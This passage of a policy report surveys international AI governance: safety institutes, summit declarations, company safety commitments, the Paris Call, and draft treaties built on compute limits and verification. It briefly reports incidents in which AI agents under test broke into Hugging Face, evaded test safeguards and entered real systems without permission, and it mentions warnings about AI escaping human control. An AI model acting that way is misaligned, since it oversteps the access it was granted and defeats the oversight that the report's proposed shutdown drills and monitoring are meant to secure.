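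This dependence applies only to closed models. Any institute can download an open-weight model, including most Chinese ones, and test it without permission from the American or Chinese government. The American review process also excludes open-weight models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Institutes without access to closed models could usefully concentrate on open-weight ones, although they would be testing them after release.

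### An agreement between two institutes

Two days after the Telegraph's report, Britain and Canada renewed their institutes' partnership, which dates from May 2024. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the countries will collaborate on security standards, share more information, and hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to test them.

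The most useful promise is to send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Network has no obvious way to do this, because six of its ten members are outside the alliance. The promise of joint testing is weaker, because the two governments are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The announcement gives no budget, deadline or number of tests, and it does not mention access to unreleased models. Neither country is home to a developer like OpenAI that could provide that access. Such agreements help institutes use the access they have well, but they do not create access when both institutes lack it.

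### Should Chinese institutes take part?

The Network's announcements do not explain why China is not a member. Timing is part of the reason. China did not sign the Seoul statement of intent, and it had no national counterpart to the other institutes until the China AI Safety and Development Association appeared in February 2025, three months after the Network's first meeting. The Network's membership had not changed by July 2026, so India, which hosted that year's AI summit, was also outside it. Politics probably explains the rest, since a US administration that hesitated to let Britain test American companies' models is unlikely to welcome Chinese testers.

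There are good technical reasons to include Chinese institutes. Chinese companies make many of the most widely used open-weight models, and Chinese testers are likely to know these models well. The Network has also tested models in Mandarin twice without an institute from mainland China. In the agent exercise, both AI judges were stricter than human graders in Mandarin but more lenient in most other languages. A Chinese institute might be able to explain this, or might grade the same answers differently because Chinese law differs. If each side uses its own methods, neither will know how to interpret the other's claim that a model is safe.

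The security objections depend on what the institutes would share. The best practice document, the testing software and the prompts from the second exercise are already public, so China would learn little that is secret from a similar exercise. It could learn more from unpublished hacking tasks, results for unreleased models and the best methods of drawing out dangerous abilities. If China joined, other members would probably stop bringing such material to meetings, and the Network would become less useful to them. Because the Chinese association does not test models itself, the Network would also have to decide which of the association's members to admit. The US Entity List would complicate admitting the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI).

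Unofficial contact is easier than official contact. For example, the programme committee of FAR AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, held on 6 July, included a computer scientist from Fudan University.

Testing in parallel would avoid most of the objections to membership. An American and a Chinese institute could start by repeating the first exercise. They would choose an open-weight model and a public benchmark, write down their settings in advance, run the test at home, and exchange scores and logs. The first exercise took three institutes about two months of weekly meetings. Repeating it would show whether the two institutes could find the cause of a disagreement together, though it would reveal little about either country's best models.

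After that, each institute could test its own country's models by the shared method and exchange only summaries. But those summaries would be hard to trust. Differences in effort and instructions alone produced the nine-point gap on the reading test, so an institute could report a reassuring score without falsifying anything. The Americans could check many of the Chinese results on open-weight models, but the Chinese would have to take most American results on trust.

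Singapore led much of the work in the second and third exercises and has tested models with BAAI. If it ran the same tests separately with an American and a Chinese institute, the two could compare their results with Singapore's without exchanging models or joining the same network.

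## Agreeing commitments among many countries

Institutes can compare test results in pairs, but a promise about how developers build and release models is worth more when more countries make it. A convener wants many members, strong commitments and a quick result, but can rarely get all three, because each extra member may object to a clause. The convener then has to weaken the clause, keep negotiating or go ahead without that member.

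Suppose each state has a 5 per cent chance of refusing a particular clause, whatever the others do. The chance that every state accepts it is 63 per cent with nine states, 34 per cent with 21, and about 1 in 20,000 with all 193 members of the UN. For all 193 to have an even chance of agreeing, each would have to be about 99.6 per cent likely to accept. Large groups do better than this because real states influence one another and diplomats can persuade them to change their minds. The calculation still helps explain why texts written for every country tend to consist of uncontroversial statements.

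The number of signatures is also a poor measure of how much of the industry a text covers. An agreement among every UN member except the United States and China would cover only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, based on the UN scientific panel's estimate.

| Framework | What the convener secured | What the convener gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | The United States and China on one text, within five months | Any duty to act |
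| Hiroshima code of conduct, 2023 | Detailed guidance for developers, also within about five months | Legal force, and China |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | A specific promise with a deadline | Legal force |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Legal force for states that ratify | Speed, and coverage of defence and most research |
| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | A seat for every UN member | Commitments |
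| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | A founding agreement within a year | Western members |
| September call, 2026 | A demand for mandatory testing | The countries with the leading developers |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Leading companies alongside states | The United States, China, deadlines and risk thresholds |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government invited China to the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park over the objections of some British politicians. The 28 countries attending and the EU agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but left each country free to decide what to do about it. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, reached a more specific agreement with leading companies that states should help test models before release.

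At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 governments and the EU agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier models, as Skelton (2024) reported for Computer Weekly. China did not sign. The ministers planned to discuss proposals before the next summit, in Paris, but the statement issued there in February 2025 contains no thresholds.

The French hosts had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened it to jobs, energy and public services. *The new AI world order emerges in Paris* (2025) describes the major powers as diverging from one another and from the original purpose of the summits. China and India signed the summit's statement, but the United States and Britain refused, apparently for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance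 and did not deal adequately with national security.

India named its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. Initially, 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The declaration is voluntary and covers safety alongside skills, access, economic growth and other themes. Leading developers separately promised to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. The White House's Michael Kratsios told the summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. His government's endorsement suggests that the declaration required little.

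The number of signatories rose from 29 at Bletchley to 61 in Paris and 88 in New Delhi, while the safety content of the summit statements shrank. Weaker safety content explains only part of the increase, since the later hosts also invited many more countries, and India wanted to speak for those without a frontier developer. Safety returned to the top of leaders' agendas in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but this happened outside the summit series. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

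### Promises by companies

In Seoul, 16 companies also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the number later rose to 20. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The framework had to explain how the company would assess severe risks, at what threshold a risk would become intolerable, and what the company would do before a model reached it. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below the threshold.

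The promise to publish was easy to check. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, the American evaluator METR listed frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies, and none of the 12 was Chinese. That is a mediocre result for a promise that only required writing a document. Still, the deadline seems to have prompted several companies to publish, since they did so in the last days before the summit.

The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to judge, because each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Neither company necessarily broke its word, because the Seoul text didn't forbid revisions. But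 competition weakened the commitment to restraint, as one would expect from the prisoner's dilemma.

Transparency caused the most public dispute. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it had honoured its commitments. Both sides could argue their case because the companies had promised to be open about their methods but had not said how soon after a release.

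The G7, a group of rich democracies, began the Hiroshima Process under Japan's presidency in May 2023. That October, it published a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as testing models before release and reporting their limits. More than 50 countries and regions have since joined a group that supports the process.

In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, added a reporting system. Developers fill in a common questionnaire on subjects such as risk assessment, security, incident handling and the labelling of AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several Japanese companies. Readers can compare developers' answers to the same question, which they can't do with the Seoul frameworks. But the OECD does not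 verify the answers, and the only consequence for a company that doesn't respond is being left off the list.

Officials updated the questionnaire in May 2026, adding data sources and encouraging developers to adopt the OECD's classification of incidents. Yet Brookings notes that none of the texts from the G7 leaders' meeting in Évian that June mentioned the process. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. The reporting system can continue without the leaders' attention because the OECD runs it, but developers have less reason to fill in a long form if leaders have lost interest in it.

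### A binding treaty with wide exemptions

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation, separate from the EU, with 46 member countries. Its members drafted the first binding international treaty on AI with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Japan and Israel, and adopted it in May 2024 after about two years. States that ratify it must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks, offer remedies to people harmed by AI, and consider whether to ban some uses.

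The negotiators paid for legal force with exemptions:

- Activities that protect national security fall outside the treaty if they respect international law, and national defence falls outside it altogether.
- Research and development are exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy.
- Each state may apply the treaty's rules directly to private companies or deal with companies by "other appropriate measures".

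These exemptions cover most of what makes frontier AI distinctive. Private companies train the models, and some of the worst incidents have happened during internal testing. A lawyer could argue that the test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face threatened people's rights and so lost its exemption. But that would matter only if the United States had ratified the treaty, and even then the country could have chosen its own measures for companies.

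The convention takes effect after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council, have ratified it. More than a dozen signed in the first year, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Canada and Japan, but by September 2025 none had ratified. Signing a treaty obliges a country not to defeat the treaty's purpose, which is a far weaker duty than carrying it out.

### The UN and China's new organisation

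All 193 UN members could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, along with companies, academics and civil society. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, had collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank help with building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A convener who wants every state to accept safety rules will therefore probably have to offer training, computing power or access to models in return.

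The United States sent a White House senior adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom. At a Brookings forum on 23 July, several officials and experts described the meeting as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape the subject, while others found the discussion abstract. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in 2027.

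The Security Council has far more power, since its decisions can bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. On 23 September 2026, executives from three leading AI companies briefed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that the briefing took place amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio told the Council that the companies themselves admit to catastrophic risks, and asked for licensing of frontier AI. The United States was unlikely to support licensing, because the executive order that President Trump signed in June expressly ruled out making it mandatory. The order instead created a voluntary scheme giving the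 government up to 30 days' access to models before release.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, welcomed that week's appeals for pacing and coordination. But he added that the urgency required practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

China has meanwhile been building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at the World AI Conference in July 2025, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China*. Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's APEC summit. A year after Li's speech, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. That August, Brookings still described Shanghai as its tentative headquarters.

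Chinese officials present the organisation as a way for countries to cooperate more closely on innovation, build their own AI industries and narrow the "intelligence gap", in contrast to exclusive clubs. When China published its 2025 action plan on AI governance, Just Security had already observed that Beijing was presenting itself as a champion of multilateralism in opposition to American export controls. Participants in the Brookings forum pointed out that no Western country and few African ones had signed, and described the launch as more about appearances than clear commitments. They also thought China had done more for other countries' capacity by releasing open-weight models than through diplomacy. Those releases do nothing for safety, however, because careless users can get the models as easily as careful ones.

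### The call of September 2026

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal on 21 September, two days before the Security Council met. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the full text and first signatories. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed at the start, as did European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. By the next day there were 21 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, a much more varied group than the G7.

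The leaders cited AI systems that had evaded test safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission. They made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make expertise and trusted evaluation available in every region.
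- UN members should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution". It would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The last idea, a fixed trigger for a meeting, goes further than anything in the four summit declarations. It would spare governments from arguing during an alarm about whether to meet. But the leaders named no thresholds or date, and agreeing to "explore" the idea does not commit them to adopting it.

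The request for mandatory testing is oddly addressed to companies, which can promise to test their models but can't make testing mandatory. Only governments can do that, and the signatories could have promised to legislate at home. A promise from the EU would have added the most weight, since its rules already apply to every developer that sells there.

The countries that did not sign matter at least as much as those that did. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as absent. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* put France's absence in its headline. None of the signatories has a developer on the scale of OpenAI or DeepSeek, so they could require the leading companies to do what the call asks only as a condition of selling in their markets.

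In *We must pressure AI companies*, Mark Brakel (2026), policy director at the Future of Life Institute, responded that governments should press companies to limit recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI) at once. Such a limit would address the danger more directly than a new institution could, but it consists entirely of restraint, and a rival has the most to gain by ignoring that kind of commitment.

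### The Paris Call

Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, some at the Élysée Palace and others by video. The French presidency published the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), while the Dutch foreign ministry published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026).

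The lists of signatories differ as well. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) names six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list from the following day adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, appears only on the Canadian list, which also names four civil society groups, including Bengio's LawZero.

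The Canadian version also omits the word "verification" from the list of areas where the participants want quick results. The French and Dutch versions list transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The omission has little practical effect because the word appears in a summary of the discussion, not in a commitment. But the governments' copies of a two-page text differed within a day, so governments should agree on a single official copy before they sign anything that a court might have to interpret.

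The signatories made three commitments.

A common framework for evaluation and risk management would include shared standards and tools, and would focus on cyber and CBRN misuse and on loss of control. The signatories will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarks and results. They think the Network could help make results comparable.

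**Responsibility according to each party's role.** Developers are to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and install ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use. The clause on internal use is valuable because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested. Governments recognise the need for clear liability when large-scale harm crosses borders.

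Developers also acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards. One method is abliteration, which alters a model's internal workings so that it stops refusing requests. The developers make no specific commitments about this danger, perhaps because Mistral and some other signatories rely on open-weight models.

**Information sharing and early warning.** The signatories want rapid alerts that build on existing arrangements for cyber incidents, and recognise the value of common categories for incidents. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. These commitments would not have obliged OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare breach any sooner, because they include no deadline.

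The United States did not sign the Paris Call, although Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Neither did xAI or any Chinese developer. The signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft partly make up for the US absence, because a company can install a shutdown mechanism without its government's consent. This does not hold for measures the White House opposes, such as early British access to new models.

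CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, says that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement. Stanciuc likewise notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. CeSIA had helped organise an appeal in September 2025 for governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, so it was judging the text against its own, much stronger demand. The criticism is still correct, because the signatories named no penalty, no inspector and no threshold at which a developer must stop. Macron could reasonably answer that fewer companies would have taken part if the text had included any of these. That would be a good defence if the signatories then used the text to agree on details, rather than simply meeting again next year to sign another.

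### Telling which promises outsiders can check

A promise is easy to check when it names who must act, describes an action others can see and sets a date. The verb is a quick guide to whether a statement promises action. In the Paris Call, "commit" usually introduces an action, while "recognize" and "acknowledge" introduce an opinion.

| What the signatories agreed | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
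| Governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers | Whether each government has opened one |
| Signatories will publish non-sensitive findings and create a public repository | Whether the repository exists, but not what they left out as sensitive |
| Developers will install ways to shut down models within their control | Nothing from outside, though an inspector could watch a drill |
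| Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Very little, since a developer can call any refusal appropriate |
| Signatories see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help | Nothing, because nobody has to do anything |

The clause on independent evaluation is also qualified. Developers will support such evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company can meet the commitment without changing anything. If the signatories had instead agreed that each developer would give every signing country's AI safety institute 14 days with a new frontier model before release, and publish the dates, any journalist could have checked compliance by comparing the dates with the launch. If OpenAI and Anthropic had followed the White House's September request to keep new models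 from the British institute, they would have broken that rule but not the clause they signed. This is also a good reason to doubt that they would have signed the stricter version.

None of the promises in the table has a deadline, so nobody can say that a signatory is late. This is the simplest fault to fix. The Seoul commitments were also voluntary, but they had a deadline, so METR could count the signatories that had met it.

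Negotiators should still avoid preferring a promise merely because it is easy to check. A government can open a whistleblower channel that nobody trusts, and a company can publish a framework with thresholds its models will never reach. The shutdown mechanism is probably the most important item in the Paris Call, but outsiders cannot see it. A better clause would require each developer to run a shutdown drill every year in front of an independent evaluator and publish whether the shutdown worked and how long it took.

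### The pull towards blocs

Governments are also forming groups around the supply of AI, which offer their members more than declarations do. The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, critical minerals and AI technology. Ten partners joined at its second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other nations signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The statement, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, favours entrepreneurship, innovation and "trusted partnership".

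A narrower agreement came in November. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* relays a Financial Times report that nine governments will work together to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. It does not name the eight partners. The word "safeguard" could mislead readers, because the accord is about protecting the AI industry from a rival, not about the safety of AI models.

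Access to American models draws countries in the same direction. At Évian, the G7 leaders discussed a scheme for "trusted partners" allowed to use the most advanced American models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. European governments lobbied to qualify, and diplomats called the conversations "delicate and evolving" in The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Participants in the Brookings forum said many members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance about access after the US government held back Anthropic's Fable 5. A government seeking access will hesitate to sign a text on mandatory testing that the US government dislikes.

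Several people at the forum feared that Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization would divide AI governance between an American camp and a Chinese one. That could harm safety, because each camp might develop its own tests and incident categories and treat the other's warnings as propaganda. The division is not yet complete, however. Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and the EU joined Pax Silica in June, and their leaders signed the September call without American support. Companies in some countries also mix American and Chinese models to save money or to avoid depending on either.

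### Small clubs or universal membership

Supporters of small clubs argue that they can agree faster and make deeper commitments. Nine like-minded states can agree on a test method in months and correct it the following year. A club can also reserve benefits for its members, such as shared computing power or early warnings, which gives outsiders a reason to accept its rules. The usual model is the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which 24 countries and the European Community signed in 1987. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and every UN member eventually joined. The comparison is a little optimistic for AI, because a handful of companies made most of the chemicals and were already developing substitutes.

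*Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes that "bridge powers", countries other than the United States and China, combine their computing power and build frontier models themselves. They could then test their own models without asking the US government. The paper finds that the computing capacity Europe and its partners already have or plan to build would probably be enough within a few years, but that keeping up with the frontier would take much more investment. It also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the available talent, since it includes people who left for American laboratories long ago and may not want to return. Another frontier developer would also add to the competition that makes restraint difficult, unless the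 group held itself to stricter rules than its rivals.

The argument for universal membership is that a club of countries cannot contain a danger that crosses borders. Countries outside a club have no reason to accept standards they didn't help write, and Chinese officials would see a Western club as another form of containment. A universal body can also bring in the large majority of states that need technical help before they can carry out any rule. Its weakness, as in the calculation above, is that one firm objection among 193 members can delay a text for years or strip it of substance while the models keep improving.

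The better choice depends on whether an outsider can undo what the members agree. Shared incident alerts and test methods help the countries that use them even if nobody else joins, so a club should start on these without waiting. But a single release by an outsider would cancel most of the benefit of a promise not to release dangerous open-weight models. That kind of promise must include the countries with developers near the frontier. There are few of them, but they include the United States and China, and neither the September call nor the Paris Call included both.

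The G20 is small enough to negotiate, and its members include the United States, China and the other four large absentees from the September call. Britain takes over the presidency after the United States, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to use it to broker a global agreement on AI. After the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that Britain wanted to take international standards for AI to the G20 in 2027. The group decides by consensus and cannot bind its members, so Burnham, like every earlier convener, will have to choose between a general text that all members sign and a dated promise on something narrow, such as incident categories, that the United States and China might both accept.

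## Designing a binding agreement and checking compliance

No binding agreement limits how developers train or release frontier AI. Researchers have drafted several such agreements, which differ on nearly every important choice.

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge models his proposals on nuclear diplomacy in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An International AI Agency, like the IAEA, would set standards, inspect facilities and help members use the technology. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, states could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules for frontier AI.

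Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California want to stop AI progress rather than supervise it. Their 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains 15 articles of treaty text, including a limit on compute. By superintelligence they mean AI far more capable than people. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke assumes a similar limit and asks when states should lift it.

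A fourth proposal, Plan A, is written as a story in which the American and Chinese governments take joint control of AI chips and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The announcement of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on it in July, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor, explains its terms.

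| | International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Safe and secure development | A halt, possibly for decades | Superintelligence no earlier than 2040 |
| Main limit | Checks on training runs above 10^26 FLOP | No training above 10^24 FLOP, and limits on research | A ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise together |
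| First members | Countries with AI safety institutes | United States and China | United States and China |
| Inspectors | The agency | A technical body, plus American and Chinese teams | Auditors from both countries |
| Reward for joining | Access to advanced chips | Continued use of AI chips under supervision | For China, a tie in a race it is losing; for others, a share of the gains |

### What to limit and at what threshold

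The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues treats any unauthorised training above a compute limit as an attempt to build superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A treaty would ideally limit what AI systems can do, but the draft limits compute because nobody could safely test whether a system could destroy humanity, and developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it.

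Belfield also uses a compute threshold, 10^26 FLOP, which he describes as the standard trigger for extra scrutiny. He expects it to rise so that it continues to cover only the few largest models. Scher and colleagues set their ban at 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times lower, and might have to lower it as algorithms improve. The thresholds would move in opposite directions because Belfield's is meant to select the largest models for scrutiny, while the ban has to stop capabilities from advancing.

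Under the ban, training below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve each run in writing, and developers could use only techniques from an approved list. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the upper limit of 10^24 FLOP, including DeepSeek-V3, which took 3 × 10^24. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

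### What 16 chips can do

To enforce these limits, states would have to put every group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared, monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they work at 40 per cent of full speed:

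16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second

At that rate, 10^22 FLOP takes about 18 days and 10^24 takes about five years. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed. Under either set of assumptions, the owner of the largest permitted cluster could within weeks reach the level at which monitoring should begin, but would need years to reach the banned level.

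The times below again assume 40 per cent use. The power figures cover only the chips, at 700 watts each. The last column gives the judgement of Scher and colleagues.

| H100 chips | Power | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 18 days | 5 years | Very hard |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 3 days | 9½ months | Hard |
| 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days | Unclear |
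| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 42 minutes | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Easy |

A government that hid 1,000 chips could therefore cross the agreement's compute threshold within a month, perhaps before anyone found them. The low threshold leaves some margin, because training a model on the scale of GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25 FLOP) would take the same chips 19 months.

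Better algorithms reduce that margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need 10^22 after about 4.2 years. Someone with 16 chips could then train a model as capable as those the treaty bans today, without telling anyone, and it would take 18 days. If they instead waited only a year and a half before starting, better algorithms would let them finish about two and a half years from now, compared with five years if they started today.

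To keep up with efficiency gains, the parties would have to divide their thresholds by three every year. The largest unmonitored cluster would shrink from 16 chips to fewer than two within two years, and inspectors would soon have to consider gaming computers. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research into more efficient training, decentralised training and better AI chips. If the restrictions cut the yearly efficiency gain from a factor of 3 to 1.5, the threshold would last about 11 years instead of four. But progress is uneven. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

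Plan A also tries to slow progress in algorithms, but without stopping researchers from publishing. When a reader called this too weak, one of the plan's authors replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. That is a real drawback, but published methods also help anyone training a model in secret.

### Who joins and who inspects

Scher and colleagues start with the United States and China because neither can pause alone for long. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Other states would join partly to get chips, since members would normally refuse to sell them to outsiders.

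Taiwan is a harder case because China would not accept it as a state party, yet one company there, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Nuclear inspections offer a precedent, since Taiwan is outside the NPT but the IAEA inspects its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States.

Belfield's proposed agency would inspect companies and data centres itself. Scher and colleagues doubt that the United States and China would rely on an agency alone. They therefore propose a technical body that would pass everything it learned to separate American and Chinese teams, which would each reach their own conclusions.

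The council above that body is the weakest part of the draft. Its first two members are the United States and China, and it acts only by consensus, even on challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own data centres. Scher and colleagues took the idea of such inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. Negotiators should copy that rule more closely, although it may not be enough, since no state asked for a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

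### What follows a breach

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order more monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Since neither of the two powers with a veto would vote to condemn itself, a serious dispute between them could go from an exchange of letters to threats of sabotage with few steps in between.

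Belfield's main penalty is milder. A state that broke the rules would lose access to new chips, but its existing ones would keep working for years, and China makes some of its own chips.

A quicker penalty would need equipment in place beforehand. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* discusses an arrangement where each country's data centres are located abroad and run only while the rival keeps sending "continue" messages. If one side cheats, the other destroys the cheater's data centres and stops sending the messages. Forethought objects that detection might take several days. By then the cheater's AI might have improved itself a great deal, or the cheater might have copied the model elsewhere.

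### How the agreement ends

Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found that none specifies conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. Most only include rules for how a dissatisfied member may leave. He grades several possible conditions for relaxing a compute limit. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but is weak evidence that AI has become safe. Progress in safety research and preparation is a more accurate test, but governments would argue over whether they had met it. A global AI project would be easy to recognise, but states would have to give up a great deal of control to create one.

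He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for lifting the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A drawback is that a government wanting to resume racing need only reject every proposal and wait.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has no end date. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. A state that leaves to race ahead on AI is unlikely to do that. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 to continue its nuclear programme, and sanctions did not stop it. Finke prefers four months' notice, about the time the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took to construct, so that members could respond if an outsider started to catch up.

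Plan A has a schedule because it expects the deal to come under strain. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A puts the chance of collapse or serious damage within ten years at about 48 per cent. If that risk is constant, the deal has a 72 per cent chance of lasting five years but only a 27 per cent chance of lasting 20. This is a good reason to decide early what the delay is for, and it weakens the case for a halt lasting decades.

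### Six layers of verification

**Chip registration** would show when chips disappeared between the factory and a declared site. Scher and colleagues want each country to list the location, type and serial numbers of its chips, update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Rivals could learn from the register how much computing power each company and ministry has. Smugglers could bypass it. Owners could also report working chips as broken, so the draft counts every chip as working until inspectors have certified its destruction. No international register exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that researchers using public sources have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but only 15 per cent of the total to a specific building.

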